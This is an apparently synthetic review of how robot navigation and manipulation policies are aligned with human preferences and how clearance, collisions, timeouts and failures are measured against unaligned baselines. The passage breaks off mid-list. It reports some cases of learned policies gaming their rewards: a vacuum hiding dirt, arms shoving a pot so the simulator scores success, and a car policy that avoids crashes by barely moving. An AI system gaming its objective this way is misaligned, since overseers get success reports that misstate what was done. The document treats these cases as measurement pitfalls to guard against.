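# Aligning robot control policies with human preferences, and testing them against unaligned baselines

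## What it means to align a robot's policy with human preferences

Aligning a robot with human preferences means training the program that controls it on people's judgements of how it behaves. Usually, a person watches the robot do the same job in two ways and picks one, and training then makes that kind of behaviour more likely. Researchers use this approach on mobile robots and robot arms and study it for automated driving. Developers use methods from the same family to train chatbots.

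A small wheeled robot crosses a room to a goal, with a person standing in between. It arrives without delay and without touching anything, but passes closer to the person than they like. The run is a complete success by the measure the robot's engineers chose. The person would have preferred a wider path, but the robot's training included no information about that preference.

### Policy, state, action, trajectory and reward

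De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024) simulated almost exactly this case in *EnQuery*, and their robot is a convenient example for defining terms. Its *policy* is the program, here a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The *state* is the network's input at any moment, made up of thirty distance readings from a laser scanner that covers the full circle around the robot out to 6 m, plus the positions of the goal and the person. The *action* is the network's output, a forward speed of up to half a metre per second and a turning rate. The network produces a new action five times a second, and the sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. A *run* is one attempt at the task from one starting scene. It ends when the robot comes within 0.4 m of the goal, hits something, or uses up 100 seconds.

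A *reward* is a number that rates what has just happened. This robot earned 20 points for reaching the goal. It lost 20 for running out of time and 2 for crossing its own path. It lost only 1.2 for a collision, but a collision also ended the run, so the robot could no longer earn the 20 points for reaching the goal. None of these rewards depended on how far the robot stayed from the person, so passing at half a metre earned the same points as passing at two metres.

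The wide pass scores slightly lower because training discounts later rewards, in this case by 2% per step. At the start of the run, a goal 50 steps away is worth about 7.3 points and a goal 60 steps away about 6.0, so taking two extra seconds to go around someone loses 1.3 points and gains none. The policy trained this way passed within 1.2 m of the person on average.

### What demonstrations leave out

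Engineers usually obtain a policy in one of two ways. *Imitation learning* uses recordings of somebody doing the task to train a network to output, in each recorded state, the action the demonstrator took. It is the main way to specialise a *vision-language-action model*, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, the standard practice is to train the model on a very large dataset, then fine-tune it on hundreds of demonstrations for each new task, usually recorded by an expert who operates the robot remotely.

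A recorded demonstration includes things the demonstrator did without paying attention to them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee, who is careful around the laptop on the table but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human. People have limited working memory and cannot watch everything at once. A network that imitates the recordings will copy the careless parts of the motion as well as the careful ones.

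People may not want a machine to behave as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students, who first drove in a simulator and later returned to ride as passengers in four automated cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that replayed another participant's driving, and one that replayed their own without their being told. Overall, they preferred a more defensive style than their own. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they *believed* was theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small, the simulator gave no sense of motion, and the difference was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, but the results still suggest that copying the user is a poor default.

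Recent vision-language-action models can finish a task without doing it the way someone wants. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on simulated tasks that came with a written preference, such as keeping away from a certain part of the table while putting down a mug. The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about motion, but it mostly ignored the preference. It scored 24.4% on a scale where a failed task gets zero and a completed one gets between zero and full marks, depending on how well the model followed the preference.

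Demonstrations can fix this when they show the preference. After fine-tuning on such demonstrations, the same model scored 85% on motion preferences, but 43% when Li and colleagues rearranged the scene. These demonstrations are hard to get from someone who may not be able to operate the robot, or may not know that they are leaving something out.

### What a task reward leaves out

*Reinforcement learning* needs no recordings. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward over a run. With this method, the omissions are things that the person who wrote the reward function left out.

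Some such rewards do account for comfort. *Socially aware navigation* is the research field concerned with robots moving among people. According to the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), every work it covers penalises the robot for coming closer to a human than a preset comfortable distance, in addition to rewarding arrival and penalising collisions. But a designer has to choose both the distance and the size of the penalty in advance.

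*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses a typical reward of this kind. The robot gains 1 point for arriving and loses 0.5 for hitting a person. It also loses points for coming within 20 cm of someone, but only 0.05 for a full second at 10 cm. Passing at 30 cm carries no penalty, which may suit a crowded corridor but does not help someone who wants a metre of space.

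*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists several reasons why rewards are hard to write, three of which matter here. A policy can collect the reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt because it is rewarded once its camera sees none. Several aims may need weighing against each other when nobody knows the right weights. And some events should be avoided no matter what, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose a finite one, such as the 1.2 points for a collision in *EnQuery*. With a finite penalty, training can in principle produce a policy that accepts collisions in return for reward elsewhere.

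### Why people compare two behaviours

Comparisons are useful because a person can pick the better of two runs without being able to write down a distance penalty or steer the robot well. Bıyık notes that selecting a trajectory is often easier than guiding a robot through the task by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent scores, and their paid raters needed only three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of short clips.

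Two trajectories together with a label saying which one the person preferred make a *preference pair*. To learn from such pairs, a training program needs some link between a choice and a score, and most of the work in this field takes it from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Give each trajectory a score R, usually the sum of a small score for every step. The probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is then

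P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the wide pass scores 2 and the close pass scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model predicts that the person picks the wide pass with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other.

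Training reverses this calculation: the program starts with the recorded choices and searches for the scores that make them as probable as possible. Because the formula yields probabilities, it allows for a person who sometimes picks the close pass by mistake. But it does not fully capture carelessness, because it puts the chance of a mistake near zero when the difference in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however large the difference.

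Comparisons also have drawbacks. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* that the person has to study two whole trajectories to give an answer that carries at most one bit of information. That answer can also hide a compromise. If one trajectory is fast but runs close to fragile objects, and the other is slow but keeps clear of them, the person has to choose between speed and care, and the label does not record the reason for the choice. Bıyık adds that a robot may need many more comparisons than demonstrations to learn a good policy, which burdens an ordinary user.

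### From base policy to aligned policy

Alignment starts with a *base policy*, also called the unaligned policy, which has had no training on preferences. It may have been trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. The developers then produce pairs of trajectories and collect a preference label for each pair. Next, they either fit a reward model (a network that scores behaviour as people would) to the labelled pairs and retrain the policy on its scores, or adjust the policy directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimization. Finally, they compare the new policy with the base policy on the same task.

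*EnQuery* started with a base policy whose closest approach to a person averaged 1.2 m, and trained four variants of it to act differently from one another. This gave pairs of trajectories that had the same start, goal and obstacles and differed only in the path. A simple program labelled the pairs without human input, always choosing the trajectory that stayed farther from the person. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels and retrained the policy on a reward made up of 6% learned score and 94% original task reward. The average closest approach rose to 3.2 m with 15 pairs but only to 2.1 m with 60, so more labels did not always make the policy keep a greater distance.

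*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that independently introduced *preference-based reinforcement learning* in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later and at first meant the same thing. Early systems handled small problems, often using features of the behaviour that researchers had chosen by hand.

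Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method to deep neural networks in a 2017 paper. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they hid the reward from the learner and gave it 700 human comparisons instead. The resulting policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. They also used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward function. They could check the policies for the first eight tasks against the known reward, but could judge the backflip only by watching it.

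### What "aligned" does and does not mean

From here on, an *aligned policy* means a policy that has been trained on human preferences, however well it performs. The term also doesn't specify whose preferences were used. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) separates methods that fit a robot to a single user from methods that pool many users' labels into one shared model. A policy aligned with the average of many users' preferences may not suit any one of them.

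An aligned policy is not necessarily safe, either. One reason is how the trajectory pairs are produced. *EnQuery* discarded every trajectory that ended in a collision before labelling, as did a later study with human participants, *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025). This is sensible if the aim is to learn about style, since anyone would reject the crash. But the labels then contain no direct examples of collisions, so alignment can affect collisions only indirectly, through habits such as keeping more distance.

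Aligning a policy with human preferences sometimes seems to reduce collisions. In *EnQuery*, the share of runs with a collision fell from 6% for the base policy to 3.4% for the policy aligned on 15 pairs, but the share that timed out rose from zero to 6.8%, and the robot reached its goal less often.

The later study is less encouraging. Thirty-one people compared trajectories in virtual reality, in video from above and in video from the standing person's viewpoint, and the researchers trained one policy on each set of labels. In 1,000 simulated runs each, the three policies had collision rates of 5.8%, 5.8% and 4.9%, against 5.2% for the policy without preference training. Clearance, the smallest distance to the person in a run, averaged 1.33 m, 1.20 m and 1.28 m, against 1.25 m. All three policies are aligned in the sense above, but their collision rates differ from the unaligned policy's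 by only three to six runs in a thousand, which chance alone could produce.

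## Measuring collisions and clearance

The differences between de Heuvel and colleagues' policies are too small to judge without knowing what the researchers counted as a collision and how they measured distance. Researchers do both differently, and many papers leave one out. Of the papers that *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* covers, 57% report a collision rate, but only 30% report how far the robot kept from people.

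After a 2022 symposium, a large group of researchers from universities and companies drew up common rules in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025). They list about twenty measures and ask researchers to state the thresholds behind each one, because a good value in one setting can be poor in another.

### What counts as a collision

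The guidelines count collisions with walls separately from collisions with people. This matters for alignment because a policy that has learned to give people more room may pass closer to the furniture. If a paper reports only the combined total, a decrease in one kind can hide an increase in the other.

On a real robot, the collision count also depends on whether an automatic emergency stop or a human operator intervened. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, fitted their robot with a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop to prevent collisions. Human operators often stop robots for the same reason. If a test counts only contact, a run that ended in an emergency stop is counted as collision-free, although the policy did nothing to avoid the person. Counting every intervention as a collision overstates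 collisions, because a nervous operator will sometimes stop a robot that would have passed safely. It is better to report contacts and interventions separately.

A *near-collision* is a run, or a planned path, in which the clearance falls below a set threshold. Near-collisions happen more often than collisions, so they can reveal a difference between two policies in a test too short to produce many collisions. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. If a policy always passes people at 25 cm, none of its runs count as near-collisions at a threshold of 20 cm, but all of them do at 30 cm.

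Researchers also differ on whether to count a run with several collisions once or once per collision. In this report, *collision rate* means the share of runs with a collision, but Francis and colleagues use the same name for the average number of collisions per run. The two figures are equal if the first collision ends the run. If the robot can carry on, a run in which it touches a wall ten times counts once under the first definition and ten times under the second.

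### Collisions inside successful runs

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measures how often robots following written directions through a building hit things and still reach their goal. Its benchmark, VLN-SAFE, tests six published navigation policies, the oldest from 2020, without retraining on 1,839 routes in simulated interiors. A run succeeds if the policy stops within 3 m of the goal, and fails if it has not stopped after 500 actions. The standard scores for this task measure arrival, efficiency and closeness to the described route, but not contact with obstacles.

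The simulator keeps a map of the floor area where the robot's body fits. A setting determines what happens when a forward step would take the robot outside that area. With *sliding*, the usual choice, a robot that hits an obstacle at an angle moves along its edge. With *blocking*, the simulator rejects the step and the robot stays roughly where it was. Under either setting, Pham and colleagues recorded a collision step whenever the simulator shortened the movement the policy had commanded.

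With sliding, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact, depending on the policy. OmniNav, which succeeded most often, also had the highest share of successful runs with contact. The median first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the run, so the robots were not just bumping into something as they arrived.

With blocking, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Depending on the policy, 44% to 91% of the successes with contact turned into failures, compared with 11% to 42% of those without contact. Some of the policies' apparent navigation skill therefore came from the simulator carrying the robot past obstacles. Pham and colleagues found the setting stated in only three of the papers they surveyed.

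The method of detecting contact also changes the result. Some programs infer a collision when the robot fails to move after a forward command. With sliding, the robot usually does move, so this test missed between 77.7% and 87.6% of the runs with contact. For a policy called ETP-R1, it found contact in 6.4% of successes, compared with 41.7% in the simulator's own record.

Pham and colleagues also built a *collision guard*, a safety filter between the policy and the robot. It blocks a forward step if a step from the same position and heading has already failed, or if the depth cameras show that the step would leave less than 5 cm between the robot and the nearest surface. After blocking a step, the guard turns the robot to the nearest clear heading, moves it forward one step and returns control to the policy. If it finds no clear heading, it only turns the robot towards the most open space.

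With blocking, the guard cut collision steps by 62% to 98% across the five policies tested and raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 points, mostly by freeing robots that would otherwise have kept pushing against the same obstacle. With sliding, where robots rarely get stuck, the success rate barely changed, but the share of runs that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

The two vetoes had different effects. On ETP-R1 with blocking, the memory of failed steps alone gave the full gain in success rate, but no more contact-free successes than having no guard. The depth check alone gave all the extra contact-free successes, but only about a third of the gain in success rate. Reporting only the success rate would therefore have left out the depth check's intended benefit, which was more successes without contact.

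Pham and colleagues also counted collision *events*, treating each unbroken series of collision steps as one event. By this count, collisions rose for three of the five policies. With the guard, OmniNav's collision steps fell from 18.7 to 7.1 per run, but its collision events rose from 3.4 to 6.3, because the guard broke long presses against an obstacle into several short touches. Which count matters more depends on what the robot is touching. All these results come from simulated scenes without moving people, and the contact data don't include force or speed.

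### Collisions per run, per metre and per minute

Two policies that attempt the same route may cover very different distances. In a hypothetical test, policies A and B each get 100 attempts at a 40 m route. An attempt ends on arrival, on a collision or after 60 seconds. Policy A stands still most of the time, while policy B drives at a metre per second.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 10 | 90 |
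| Timeouts | 85 | 0 |
| Collisions | 5 | 10 |
| Total distance | 0.5 km | 3.8 km |
| Total time | 95 min | 63 min |
| Collisions per run | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 10 | 2.6 |
| Collisions per minute | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Policy B has twice as many collisions per run as policy A but about a quarter as many per kilometre. B looks three times worse per minute because A's long waits add time without adding much risk. B is the safer choice for someone who wants 90 deliveries made, because A would need about 900 runs and have about 45 collisions, compared with 10 for B.

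*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve driving policies that differ mainly in the reward they learned from. By the end of training in a driving simulator, a policy trained only with a penalty for collisions crashed in 8.3% of its runs, while one trained with a reward function written by a language model crashed in 93%. But the first policy had learned to avoid collisions by hardly moving. It covered 14 m in an average run, and the second covered 1,284 m. Per kilometre, the first had 131 collisions and the second had 0.81.

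Rates per kilometre are unreliable when the distances are this short. Dividing the first policy's collision rate by its average distance gives about 6 collisions per kilometre, but the published figure is 131. It may be so high because averaging per-kilometre rates gives great weight to stretches in which the car barely moved.

Alignment can distort the collision rate per metre as well. Suppose a policy has 5 collisions in 100 runs of 10 m each, or 5 per kilometre. After alignment it takes a wider path around people, so each run is 12 m long, and it still has 5 collisions. The rate falls to 4.2 per kilometre, so the policy appears to improve by 17% only because its path is longer. When both policies attempt the same routes, collisions per run are the fairer comparison, provided the distances and the number of arrivals are also reported.

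### How hard the robot hits

A light touch and a crash count equally in all of these rates. Huang and colleagues retrained three of their policies without a collision penalty and tested them on ten routes. VLM-RL had the fewest collisions, 0.13 per run, at an average impact speed of 4.59 km/h. DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 per run, at an average of 0.69 km/h. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so an impact at the higher speed carries about 44 times as much energy. Which policy is safer therefore depends on whether they are compared by the number of collisions or by their severity. Neither policy learned from human preference labels, but counting collisions alone could also mislead a comparison of aligned and unaligned policies.

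With ten routes and three training runs of each policy, the two rates amount to only about four and six collisions, and the impact speeds varied widely between training runs. But the difference in severity recurs elsewhere in the study. Huang and colleagues also took the versions trained with a collision penalty and tested them in four simulated towns that were new to them. DriveVLM-RL had the lowest average impact speed of the three policies in every town, although it collided more often than VLM-RL in three of the four.

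Averages of impact speed also need a stated denominator. During training, Huang and colleagues recorded impact speed at every time step, entering zero when there was no collision. In testing, they averaged over collisions only. As a result, VLM-RL's "collision speed" is 0.008 km/h in one table and 10.09 km/h in another. Huang and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two.

A robot arm has to touch things to do its work, so researchers must first decide which contacts are unwanted. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines these as contacts with any object other than the one the task is about. It measures the largest force in a run, the number of unwanted contacts and their total impulse. It also reports a success rate that gives a successful run less credit the more unwanted contacts it includes.

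*Impulse* is force multiplied by the time for which it acts. A knock of 50 newtons that lasts a fiftieth of a second has an impulse of 1 newton-second, while a push of 5 newtons that lasts two seconds has an impulse of 10. The largest force is higher for the knock, which might chip a cup, but the impulse is higher for the push, which might slide the cup off the table. Deng and colleagues convert both measures to a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to rank policies but not to determine whether a contact would hurt someone.

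One of their tasks shows why such measures are needed alongside the success rate. The instruction is to lift a can and place it next to a pot, but the simulator checks only where the two objects end up. Some policies learned to shove the pot towards the can instead, and the simulator counted this as a success. Deng and colleagues looked for successful runs in which the pot had moved at least 10 cm. With one training method, the share of such runs varied from 0.6% to 20% between repeated trainings. When they tried that method on a real arm, the arm shoved the pot in 5 of 25 trials and placed the can properly in only 2.

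### What a clearance figure describes

Clearance can mean the robot's distance to people or its distance to any obstacle. Francis and colleagues list these as separate measures. Aligning a policy with people's wishes about personal space should mainly change the distance to people. If a paper reports only the distance to the nearest obstacle, a wall beside the robot's path can hide that change.

Papers may measure the distance between a robot and a person from edge to edge or from centre to centre. *RESONATE* (2026), a test environment for service robots among people, measures from the robot's boundary to the person's. If a round robot has a radius of 25 cm and a person has a radius of 30 cm, centres one metre apart leave a gap of 45 cm, and the two touch when their centres are 55 cm apart. Comparing figures from papers that measure distance differently can therefore produce an error of about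 half a metre.

"Average minimum distance" can also mean either the smallest distance in each run, averaged over all runs, or the distance to the nearest person at each moment, averaged over the whole run. If a robot spends a minute 3 m from the nearest person and then one second at 20 cm, the first gives 0.2 m for that run and the second gives about 2.95 m. The definition in *RESONATE* could be read either way.

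Even the first kind of average can hide danger. Suppose policy C passes people at between 0.9 and 1.1 m in each of 100 runs, with a mean of 1.0 m. Policy D passes at 1.1 m in 90 runs and at 0.1 m in the other 10, so its mean is also 1.0 m. The worst-case clearance is 0.9 m for C but 0.1 m for D, and with a threshold of 0.2 m, D has near-collisions in 10% of its runs while C has none. If alignment turned C into D, the robot would become much more dangerous, even though its mean clearance stayed the same and people had more room in 90% of runs.

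The smallest distance in a test would expose D, but it depends on one run and tends to shrink as the test gets longer. The fifth percentile, the value that only 5% of runs fall below, is steadier and still separates the two policies. Francis and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution, for instance as a histogram, because outliers matter most for safety.

Average clearance also depends on which runs are included. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) calculate clearance from successful runs only. They argue that failed runs, which are often shorter and end abruptly, would distort the figure. But if a policy fails in the most crowded scenes, its average then covers only its easier runs.

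In a simulated corridor with 15 people, Soualhi and colleagues added a reward term that discouraged a policy from closing in on people quickly. Average clearance rose from 0.16 m to 0.35 m, but the collision rate also rose, from 27% to 37%, and success fell from 72% to 59%. Some of the extra clearance may come from difficult runs dropping out of the average. They suggest this explanation for another experiment, in which policies with a narrow field of view had larger clearances but lower success. Comparing two policies only on the starting scenes that both completed would remove most of this effect.

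### Success, timeouts, path length and time

A robot can get excellent safety scores in an empty room by never moving. One policy that Huang and colleagues tested had no collisions, drove 3.6 m on average and never reached a destination. Such a policy has a low success rate, but so does one that often crashes. To tell them apart, researchers also need the *timeout rate*, the share of runs that reach the time limit without success or collision. In *EnQuery*, for example, collisions fell after alignment, but timeouts rose by more.

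A timeout can also hide contact. With blocking, the StreamVLN policy in VLN-SAFE timed out in 52.9% of its runs. The collision guard reduced this to 1.1%, which suggests that in most of those runs the robot had been stuck against an obstacle. The timeout rate also depends on the time limit, since a strict limit makes slow, careful runs fail.

Path length and travel time show how much efficiency a robot loses by keeping more clearance. When Soualhi and colleagues added a reward based on personal space to the same policy, in a scene where people crossed paths in the open, clearance rose from 0.48 m to 0.65 m. The average path grew from 11.8 m to 12.6 m and the average time from 11.5 to 12.0 seconds, while the collision rate hardly changed. Many people would accept a slightly longer trip for the extra clearance, but they can only judge this if the paper gives all the figures.

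A popular score, *success weighted by path length*, combines two of them. For a successful run it equals the shortest possible path divided by the path the robot took, and for a failed run it is zero. If the shortest path is 10 m and the robot travels 12.5 m, the run scores 0.8. This suits a robot in an empty building, but it penalises the detours that an aligned policy may have learned to make for someone's comfort. A lower score after alignment may therefore mean either that the policy navigates worse or that it follows people's preferences.

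### What distance can say about comfort

Francis and colleagues treat comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. Distance affects it, as do speed, jerky motion and whether the robot cuts people off. People tolerate a closer pass in a narrow corridor or a lift, and it is acceptable for a hospital robot to be less polite when rushing an emergency drug to a doctor.

Studies often use *proxemics*, the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of how much space people keep around themselves, to estimate comfort from distance. Francis and colleagues set the outer limit of the intimate zone at 0.45 m and the personal zone at 1.2 m. Soualhi and colleagues use 0.25 m and 0.45 m for zones with the same names. A claim that a robot stayed out of people's personal space is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the distance used.

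Jafari and colleagues tested the link between distance and comfort directly. They asked 32 volunteers to walk towards a robot in a hallway, five times each, and to rate their comfort from 1 to 5. An operator steered the robot by remote control, but the volunteers believed it drove itself. Comfort rose sharply at around half a metre of clearance and levelled off beyond that. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, comfort had a correlation of 0.219 with the smallest distance and 0.214 with the robot's speed.

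People's ratings correlated most strongly with *projected time to collision*, the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 2 m apart and closing at 1 m/s, the projected time is two seconds. The correlation fits the intuition that a fast robot at one metre can be more alarming than a slow one at half a metre. However, a predictor based on distance classified the ratings better than one based on projected time. The half-metre figure may not hold for other people or slower machines, because the volunteers were mostly in their twenties, most were already familiar with mobile robots, and the robot moved at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, much faster than the one in *EnQuery*.

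The same team compared two navigation algorithms with human remote control in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026). Pedestrians found the robot more comfortable under remote control than under either algorithm, and judging by their ratings, smoother movement was the likely reason.

People also change their behaviour around a robot, which affects both clearance and collisions. The 2023 preprint of *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* describes several cases in which robots that had performed well around their developers collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. In such a test, people's caution accounts for part of the clearance, so a new policy tested with the same colleagues may score better than it should.

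For these reasons, Francis and colleagues recommend first rejecting bad policies in simulation with computed measures such as clearance, then asking people who have met the robot how the encounter felt. They warn that such surveys are expensive and hard to reproduce, and that answers depend on culture and familiarity with robots.

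## Describing the unaligned policy before changing it

Developers can only show that alignment changed clearance or collisions if they measured both beforehand. So they first need a *profile* of the base policy, which describes what it does in a fixed set of scenes, how often it fails, and how. The profile also helps them decide whether to train on preferences at all, because preference training can correct bad behavior more easily than it can teach a missing skill.

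### Three kinds of base policy

A base policy's typical faults depend on how its developers trained it. Reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the goal and penalizes collisions tends to produce a policy that reaches goals, avoids collisions and does little else. The base policy of de Heuvel and colleagues reached its goal in 94% of runs, mostly by heading straight for it and turning only to avoid obstacles. A robot like this can already navigate, so people's complaints are likely to be about how it gets there.

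Other base policies imitate human driving. GNM and ViNT are navigation models that learned from recordings of many different robots. They predict a short path from camera images and a goal, and a separate controller follows it. OmniVLA does a similar job but builds on a large vision-language-action model (VLA). In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) point out that recordings of remote-controlled driving include joystick noise, delays and the operator's own habits, and that the operator's route isn't always the best one available. They fine-tuned all three models on such recordings and tested them on other recordings. GNM's planned paths had 5,529 near-collisions, ViNT's had 5,192 and OmniVLA's had 2,453.

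Navigation models trained by imitation also misjudge what is in front of them. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) tested five, including GNM and ViNT, on two robots in five real environments. The models collided often and confused places that looked alike. A policy trained by imitation may therefore have copied bad habits and also lack skills, and a collision count doesn't show which problem caused the collisions.

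VLAs fine-tuned on successful demonstrations also often can't recover from a mistake. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected simulated scenes in which a robot arm had already gone wrong, such as by knocking over the bowl it was meant to pick up. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of one standard set of tasks from the normal start, but 15.6% from these states. It succeeded 40.8% of the time when it only had to retry a failed grasp, and 9% to 13% of the time when something had moved or blocked the way. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models mainly learn to copy actions from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

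These policies can also depend on details of the setup that a person would barely notice. According to the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), changing the camera's viewpoint cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 95.3% to 16.8%.

### How to make the profile

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out a protocol for comparing policies through tests on real robots. Most of its steps also work for profiling a single policy.

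Developers begin by freezing the policy. They need to save the network's weights and fix its numerical precision, how often it produces an action, how many past images it receives, and how many actions the robot carries out before the policy receives a new image. Liu and colleagues found that recovery got worse as this last number rose from 4 to 32. Gao and colleagues describe a test in which the OpenVLA model succeeded in 71.3% of real runs at its normal precision but 58.1% at 8-bit precision, apparently because the conversion slowed it down. If developers change such a setting during alignment, they can't tell whether a later difference came from the preferences or the setting.

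Next, they choose the starting scenes and write down what counts as success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show why the wording matters with the example of a robot that poured ice into a sink, then hesitated over the table and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of them counted this as a failure and a third as a success. They recommend that the task's designer write the criteria and someone else judge the runs, because a second person is more likely to notice a gap in the wording.

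The scenes should include hard ones. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) compares a new navigation method with GNM, ViNT and a similar model called NoMaD, but leaves out crowds because every method did badly there. That may be reasonable for ranking methods, but a profile should show where the policy stops working, and easy scenes can hide this entirely. In *CARE* (2025), ViNT and NoMaD each completed ten out of ten runs in a familiar environment without a collision, but did worse around unfamiliar obstacles or moving people.

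Developers record the outcome of every run, including timeouts, retries and human interventions, and report counts as well as percentages. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials a success rate was based on.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also have the evaluator answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each run. One of their policies for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but nearly always failed to lift the pancake afterwards. Evaluators make mistakes with such lists, so *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) had other people check about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs. The reviewers disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those they checked, which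 matters if the expected improvement is only a few percentage points.

Some of these answers can come from a formula. Suppose the rule is that the robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If d(t) is the distance at time t, the run's *robustness* is

robustness = smallest value of d(t) − 0.5 over the run

A run with a closest approach of 0.8 m scores +0.3, and one with 0.42 m scores −0.08. The sign shows whether the robot kept the rule, and the size shows by how much. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend this kind of score, but one of their examples shows how it can mislead. The rule was that a robot arm should stay off the table while pushing a bowl. Runs in which the arm missed the bowl got the highest scores, because the arm can't break a rule about pushing without touching the bowl.

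### Scene types and failure types

Two policies with the same overall average can fail in different situations. *Narrate2Nav* tested each method ten times in each of four kinds of scene. ViNT and NoMaD both averaged 5.75 successes out of ten, but ViNT collided in 8 of 10 head-on encounters and 3 of 10 runs at intersections, while NoMaD collided in 5 of the head-on encounters and 7 of the intersection runs. The average doesn't show that people labelling ViNT's behaviour would need to see many head-on encounters.

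Policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and in six of its seven failures it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second succeeded in 14 of 20 and picked up the bar every time, but in all six of its failures it put the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray.

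A short list of failure categories is often enough to describe the unaligned policy. *NavWAM* (2026) labels each failed run of a real mobile robot as either drift (the robot wandered off) or collision. OmniVLA failed 10 of 24 runs, 7 of them labelled as collisions, though that label also covered runs in which the operator stopped the robot for safety.

One failure often leads to another, so developers need a rule for choosing the label. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a low-cost real arm and say they assigned each failed run one main cause. But for the ACT policy, their figures put an unstable grasp in 94% of failures, repeated useless movements in 92%, and a wrong estimate of the task's state in 98%. The labels overlap, so they are little help in finding what went wrong first. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action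 Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a better rule, which is to replay the video and logs and label the run by the earliest error that led to the failure. For example, if the gripper closes beside a cup and the arm then carries nothing to the shelf, the failure is a missed grasp.

Finally, developers save the scenes so they can run both policies in them later. They should not collect preference pairs in these scenes, because the aligned policy might then do well there without having improved elsewhere. Seneviratne and colleagues, for example, kept 25 of their 124 recordings out of all training.

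The base policy should run again alongside the aligned one, because its earlier results may no longer hold. After their lab was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested an unchanged shirt-folding policy on four starting layouts where it had succeeded 13 times out of 20. It failed all eight new attempts. If they had trained it on preferences in between, they might have blamed the training. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* describes a practical way to compare the policies. An operator matches the scene to a saved picture overlaid on the camera view, runs every policy once in random order without knowing which is which, and then moves on to the next scene.

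### The flow-field plot

Numbers from separate runs don't show what a mobile robot would do from the places where nobody started it. De Heuvel and colleagues introduced a plot that covers a whole scene at once:

1. Divide the floor into squares of 0.25 m and place the simulated robot in the centre of each free square, facing the goal.
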